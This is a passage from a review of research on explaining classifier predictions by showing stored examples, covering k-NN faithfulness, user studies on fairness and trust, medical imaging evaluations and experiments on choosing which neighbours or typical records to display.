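Dodge accepts that listing the neighbours is a sound way to explain a k-NN prediction. If there are two classes, all votes count equally and every neighbour is shown, most of the neighbours always have the predicted label, so the contradictions that affected 16% of the defendants cannot occur. Support can still be weak, as in a vote of three to two, but this accurately shows that the decision was close. The defence applies to few systems in practice. A 2021 survey of competitors on the data-science site Kaggle did not list k-NN as an option, and Dodge calculates that at most 3.3% could have been using it.

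In a footnote, Dodge adds that the other objections may still apply to k-NN. Those about distance and missing features clearly do, since distance matters even more when the neighbours decide the prediction than when they are only displayed. Dodge also points out that the same distance can mean different things in different places. A small change to the query makes no difference far from the boundary between two classes, but it can flip the prediction near the boundary. A list of neighbours does not show where the boundary is, but a removal set or the smallest change that flips the prediction gives some idea of how close it is.

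Dodge's objection about the strength of evidence is harder to answer. Someone deciding whether a system is fit for use needs strong evidence, and relying on a few similar cases is the fallacy of "proof by example". Dodge gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer is true, but it doesn't justify the robberies. Similarly, a list of five infected neighbours shows how a k-NN classifier reached "infected", but not whether its way of comparing patients is any good. Accuracy on many new patients would be better evidence, and no explanation of a single prediction can replace it.

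## Do people judge better when they are shown the examples?

A doctor who sees the five stored patient records behind a classifier's diagnosis might like having them, learn to predict the classifier's output for other patients, make more correct diagnoses, or notice when the classifier is wrong. These outcomes need separate tests because they can conflict. For example, records that make every diagnosis more convincing may please doctors but also lead them to accept more wrong diagnoses.

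For a long time, researchers mostly assumed these benefits without testing them. Dodge cites a survey by Mark Keane and Eoin Kenny of 1,102 papers on post hoc explanation by example. Fewer than five included adequate user tests. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake categorised 16 projects on explaining case-based reasoning. Only five tested their explanations on people, and one of those used just two experts.

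### Do people like examples?

In the earliest user study that Gates and Leake know of, people found examples significantly more convincing than rules. Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, built a case-based system that predicts people's blood-alcohol levels. They asked 37 people how convincing its predictions were with no explanation, with a rule, or with the stored case that the system had used. The case explanations were also faithful, since the system did predict from the cases it showed. But the participants rated only how convincing the explanations were, so the result doesn't show whether they could tell a right prediction from a wrong one.

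Later studies asked about fairness and got the opposite result. Binns and colleagues (2018) wrote explanations of automated decisions, such as loans and insurance prices, in four styles:

- Case: a description of a similar earlier customer and what happened to them.
- Demographic: the share of people in various groups who had a given outcome.
- Input influence: how strongly each feature counts for or against the person.
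- Sensitivity: which changes to the person's details would have changed the decision.

In an insurance example that Dodge reproduces, the case is Claire, a 38-year-old customer who drove 850 miles a month, sometimes broke the speed limit and had one accident the following year. Participants judged case-based explanations like this less appropriate than sensitivity-based ones, and the process behind them less fair. In the loan scenario, they also thought the outcome less deserved. The difference appeared mainly when the same people saw several styles side by side, so customers who only ever see case-based explanations might not mind them.

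Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) used the same four styles to explain predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and participants again judged the case style least fair. Some said it revealed little about how the program reached its conclusion. Others thought there were too few matching people, or that too small a majority of them had the predicted outcome. One objected that a defendant had been compared with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended.

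These results don't contradict the blood-alcohol study, because an explanation can be convincing without being fair. The kind of prediction probably matters too. Alcohol affects similar bodies in similar ways, so another drinker's reading is good evidence, but a loan applicant may reasonably object to being judged by what a stranger did with a loan.

### Did unfaithful explanations cause the low ratings?

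Su and colleagues respond to the unfavourable studies by pointing out that none of the case-based systems in them gave faithful explanations. This is true of the reoffending study, whose predictions came from a logistic regression. But unfaithfulness can explain the low ratings only if it changed something the participants could see.

In the insurance example, seeing the description of Claire probably didn't help participants judge better. The description doesn't show whether her record affected the new customer's price. An insurer with a real k-NN classifier could print the same text, and participants would have had no reason to rate it differently.

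The reoffending study is less clear-cut. Its method could produce explanations that visibly contradicted the prediction. Giving each neighbour an equal vote and showing all of them would have avoided this, so people might have rated a faithful system more highly.

Even a faithful explanation would not answer the complaint about the 22 defendants. If a k-NN classifier used 23 neighbours and predicted "will reoffend" by 12 votes to 11, listing those neighbours would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but a participant could still say that 23 people are too few and that 12 is barely a majority. Faithfulness also doesn't answer the complaint that a list of people reveals little about how the program works, since the list leaves out why those people counted as similar. Su and colleagues are right about the systems, but their reply accounts for only part of the dislike.

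Their reply would also exclude much of the favourable evidence, because many of the studies that found benefits from examples showed them next to the predictions of a neural network that did not classify by a vote among stored examples. The blood-alcohol study is an exception.

### Predicting what the model will do

Showing people examples doesn't seem to teach them much about how a model behaves. Van der Waa and colleagues, whose results Dodge quotes, compared rules, examples and no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but the researchers report no such gain for examples. They suggest that both kinds of explanation give details of a single decision without the reasoning behind it. A rule at least states a condition that people can apply to the next case, while a list of neighbours only helps if they can guess which records the system will count as similar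 to that case.

Tests of this kind can also be a poor guide to real use. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, summarises an experiment that compared rules and examples as explanations, both in real decisions and in proxy tasks, which are artificial exercises such as predicting the model's answer. In the proxy tasks, people trusted the examples more than the rules and found them less demanding. When they made decisions themselves, they trusted the rules more and found them more helpful. Both kinds of explanation improved the joint performance of person and model, with no significant difference between them.

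Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) noted that no large-scale user study had yet compared counterfactual explanations with other kinds, such as causal explanations.

### Do doctors make better decisions?

The largest body of recent evidence comes from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI predictions from medical images. Most studies used heatmaps, such as saliency maps. Only 11 used example-based explanations, but the review found their results the most consistently positive.

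That finding is weaker evidence about stored records than it seems, because the reviewers' example-based category includes learned prototypes and counterfactual images, which a program makes by altering the patient's own image until the prediction changes. The study they consider the strongest evidence for the category had 118 participants and compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and none of the counterfactual images was a real patient's record.

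In the 2024 study most directly relevant to stored records, Federico Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 clinicians similar cases to compare with the patient's. The clinicians' accuracy was 78.8% without the cases and 80.9% with them, a gain of about one correct answer in every 48. An effect this small could easily differ in another group of 16. Still, the reviewers report that the cases did not make the clinicians complacent, and they could not report the same for most heatmaps.

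A test of whether examples improve people's judgement needs a group that sees the prediction without examples, to separate the effects of the two. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures would have made the heatmap appear to add six points.

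Clinicians' opinions can't replace such tests. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged what they had understood about a model's output. Yet 21 of the 51 studies in the review relied on expert inspection or questionnaires and didn't measure whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnoses.

Only four of the studies took place during patient care, and none of these four used examples. In one of them, 45 emergency doctors who received accurate predictions with heatmaps did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because they had few participants, and none measured whether patients did better.

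### Noticing when the model is wrong

An explanation by examples can hide a mistake. If a classifier confuses two species of tern, it can always find a few photographs of the wrong species that look much like the query. A user who sees only those photographs will probably accept the wrong prediction.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested a system that classifies photographs of 200 bird species in two steps. An ordinary network proposes the ten most likely species. A second network then compares the new photograph with the nearest training photograph of each, and the system combines the two networks' scores. The stored photographs therefore affect the prediction, although the system doesn't decide by counting their labels.

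The researchers recruited 60 volunteers without special knowledge of birds. Each volunteer saw 30 test photographs, each shown with the system's answer and five training photographs, and had to accept or reject the answer. One group saw five training photographs of the predicted species, while the other saw one of each of the five most likely species. The researchers drew the test photographs from a pool in which half of the system's answers were wrong.

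| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph of each of five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct judgements overall | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Correct judgements overall if 11.4% of answers were wrong | 83.2% | 76.3% |

The group that saw only the predicted species did little better than guessing, because they accepted about 85% of all answers. Those who saw several species rejected more than twice as many wrong answers, but still accepted half of them. *Probable-Class Nearest-Neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, reports that showing several likely breeds also improved people's accuracy on photographs of dogs.

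The last row of the table puts the gain in a different light. It applies each group's acceptance and rejection rates to the system's normal error rate of 11.4%. The ranking then reverses, because people who see several species also reject more right answers, and right answers are far more common in normal use. Somebody who accepted every answer without looking would be right 88.6% of the time and beat both groups. At these rates, showing several species gives more correct judgements only if the system is wrong more than about 29% of the time. (People may become more or less suspicious as errors become rarer, so these are rough figures.)

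Which display is better therefore depends on what happens after a person rejects a prediction. Out of 1,000 photographs, people who see several species would catch about 56 of the 114 errors instead of 25, but would wrongly reject 179 right answers instead of 80. That is roughly three extra false alarms for each extra error they catch. The extra rejections could be worthwhile if they only mean that a second doctor looks at an X-ray, but they would do more harm than good if they mean ignoring the classifier.

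Every group in the experiment saw photographs, so it compares two ways of choosing examples and can't show whether people need examples. Van der Waa and colleagues included a group that got no explanation. Neither examples nor rules improved people's performance over that group's, and both seemed to lead people to follow advice even when it was wrong.

Medical studies have found the same problem. One study in Ud Din and colleagues' review gave six clinicians an explanation that combined prototypes with scores for medical features, and it raised their confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the model's mistakes, and only two of those had positive results. Both were by Cabitza's group. One was the study of similar cases, and in the other, seeing evidence for and against a diagnosis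 improved ten clinicians' accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the system.

Nguyen's and Cabitza's results both suggest that people catch more errors when the display gives them an alternative to consider than when every example supports the prediction. This is a problem for k-NN classifiers, because a unanimous vote produces the same display that misled the birdwatchers. When all five neighbours belong to the same wrong species, showing them explains the prediction faithfully but gives the user no other species to compare.

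### Which records are worth showing?

A designer can also show records that did not vote, as long as the display labels them as such. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) distinguishes several kinds of example by their relation to the query. A similar example is a record near the query, a counterfactual is the nearest record that gets a different prediction, and a semi-factual is a distant record that gets the same prediction.

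An invented case shows what a user can learn from each. A man has drunk six units of alcohol in an hour, and a classifier with k = 1 predicts that he is over the driving limit. The stored records below describe men of the same weight who drank over the same length of time, so only the number of units differs.

| Record | Units | Label | What it tells the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 6.5 | over | Someone who drank slightly more was over the limit |
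| Nearest with the other label | 4 | under | Someone who drank two units less was under it |
| More marginal, same label | 5 | over | Even someone who drank less was over it |

Only the nearest record determines the prediction, but it is the least persuasive of the three because the man can reply that he drank less. Cummins and Bridge argue that a convincing precedent should be similar to the query but more marginal. If five units put a similar man over the limit, six should too. The user can also tell roughly where the boundary lies from this record and that of the man who drank four units, but not from the nearest record alone.

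Poché and colleagues define the semi-factual as the farthest record with the same prediction. Taken literally, this definition would select the wrong record here if the memory also held a man who drank 12 units. His record would be the farthest with the label "over", but it would be useless as an argument about six. A useful semi-factual has to lie between the query and the other class, so the designer needs to know which direction the boundary is in. That is easy with units of alcohol but much harder with an embedding of 1,024 unnamed numbers.

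There is more reason to include the record with the other label in a faithful explanation than the marginal record. With k = 1, the classifier predicts "over" because the nearest "over" record is closer than the nearest "under" record, so both distances matter. The marginal record plays no part in the prediction, so deleting it would leave the prediction unchanged, and a user who successfully disputed it would gain nothing.

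The nearest case might not be the best one to show, and *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) recommends choosing cases for their usefulness as explanations. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (Walsh and Cunningham, 2006) describes a system that already did this for the treatment of bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. The system picked precedents that supported its recommendation and showed them with a text on the relevant features and an estimate of its confidence. This may persuade a doctor, but picking only supporting cases removes the alternatives that seem to help people catch errors.

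Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005), in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, evaluated a more balanced design. The system shows a supporting case and explains how that case differs from the query. If its confidence is below a threshold, it also shows a case with the opposite label. This could reduce false alarms like those in the bird experiment, since users would see an alternative only when the prediction was doubtful. It would not help when the system was confident but wrong. Only 12 people took part in the evaluation.

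### Typical examples instead of near ones

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested the effect of showing people typical records. They recruited 98 native English speakers and used handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Participants saw 36 of a neural network's predictions, half of them wrong, each with three training images of the predicted digit. They rated their agreement with each prediction from 1 to 5.

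One group saw the training images closest to the query. The other saw images chosen to be typical of the predicted digit:

1. For each digit, the program makes an average image by taking the median value of every pixel.
2. It finds the regions of the image that matter most to the network when it recognises that digit.
3. It picks the three training images that differ least from the average image in those regions.

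The typical images helped people find errors. Participants who saw them rated wrong predictions 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the other group, while the two groups rated right predictions almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). The group that saw the images judged 70% of the predictions correctly instead of 65%, or about two more out of 36, and took 12.9 seconds per image instead of 15.7. The improvement didn't come from rejecting both right and wrong predictions more often, as it did in the bird experiment.

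The likely reason is that a wrongly classified digit resembles unusual members of the wrong class. The nearest training images are these unusual members, so they make the mistake look reasonable. If a digit is wrongly classified as a 4, seeing a typical 4 makes the mistake easier to spot.

Participants didn't notice that they had been helped. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations, how satisfied they were or how much they trusted the system. Asking only for opinions would have missed the effect of the choice of images.

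However, the formula that ranks these typical images compares each training image with the average digit and does not use the query, so the images are not really neighbours of the query. If the formula ranks the whole class, as Ford and Keane describe, every image classified as a 4 comes with the same three examples. The display then works as a reference chart for people who can't read the script. Someone who reads Kannada, or a radiologist who has seen thousands of healthy lungs, may not need such a chart.

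Replacing the neighbours with typical records would also make a k-NN classifier's explanation unfaithful, because typical records often have no vote in the prediction. A designer could instead show the neighbours that voted, then add a typical record of the predicted class and the nearest record of the second most likely class, both marked as comparisons. This makes the explanation longer, and neither experiment tested the combination.
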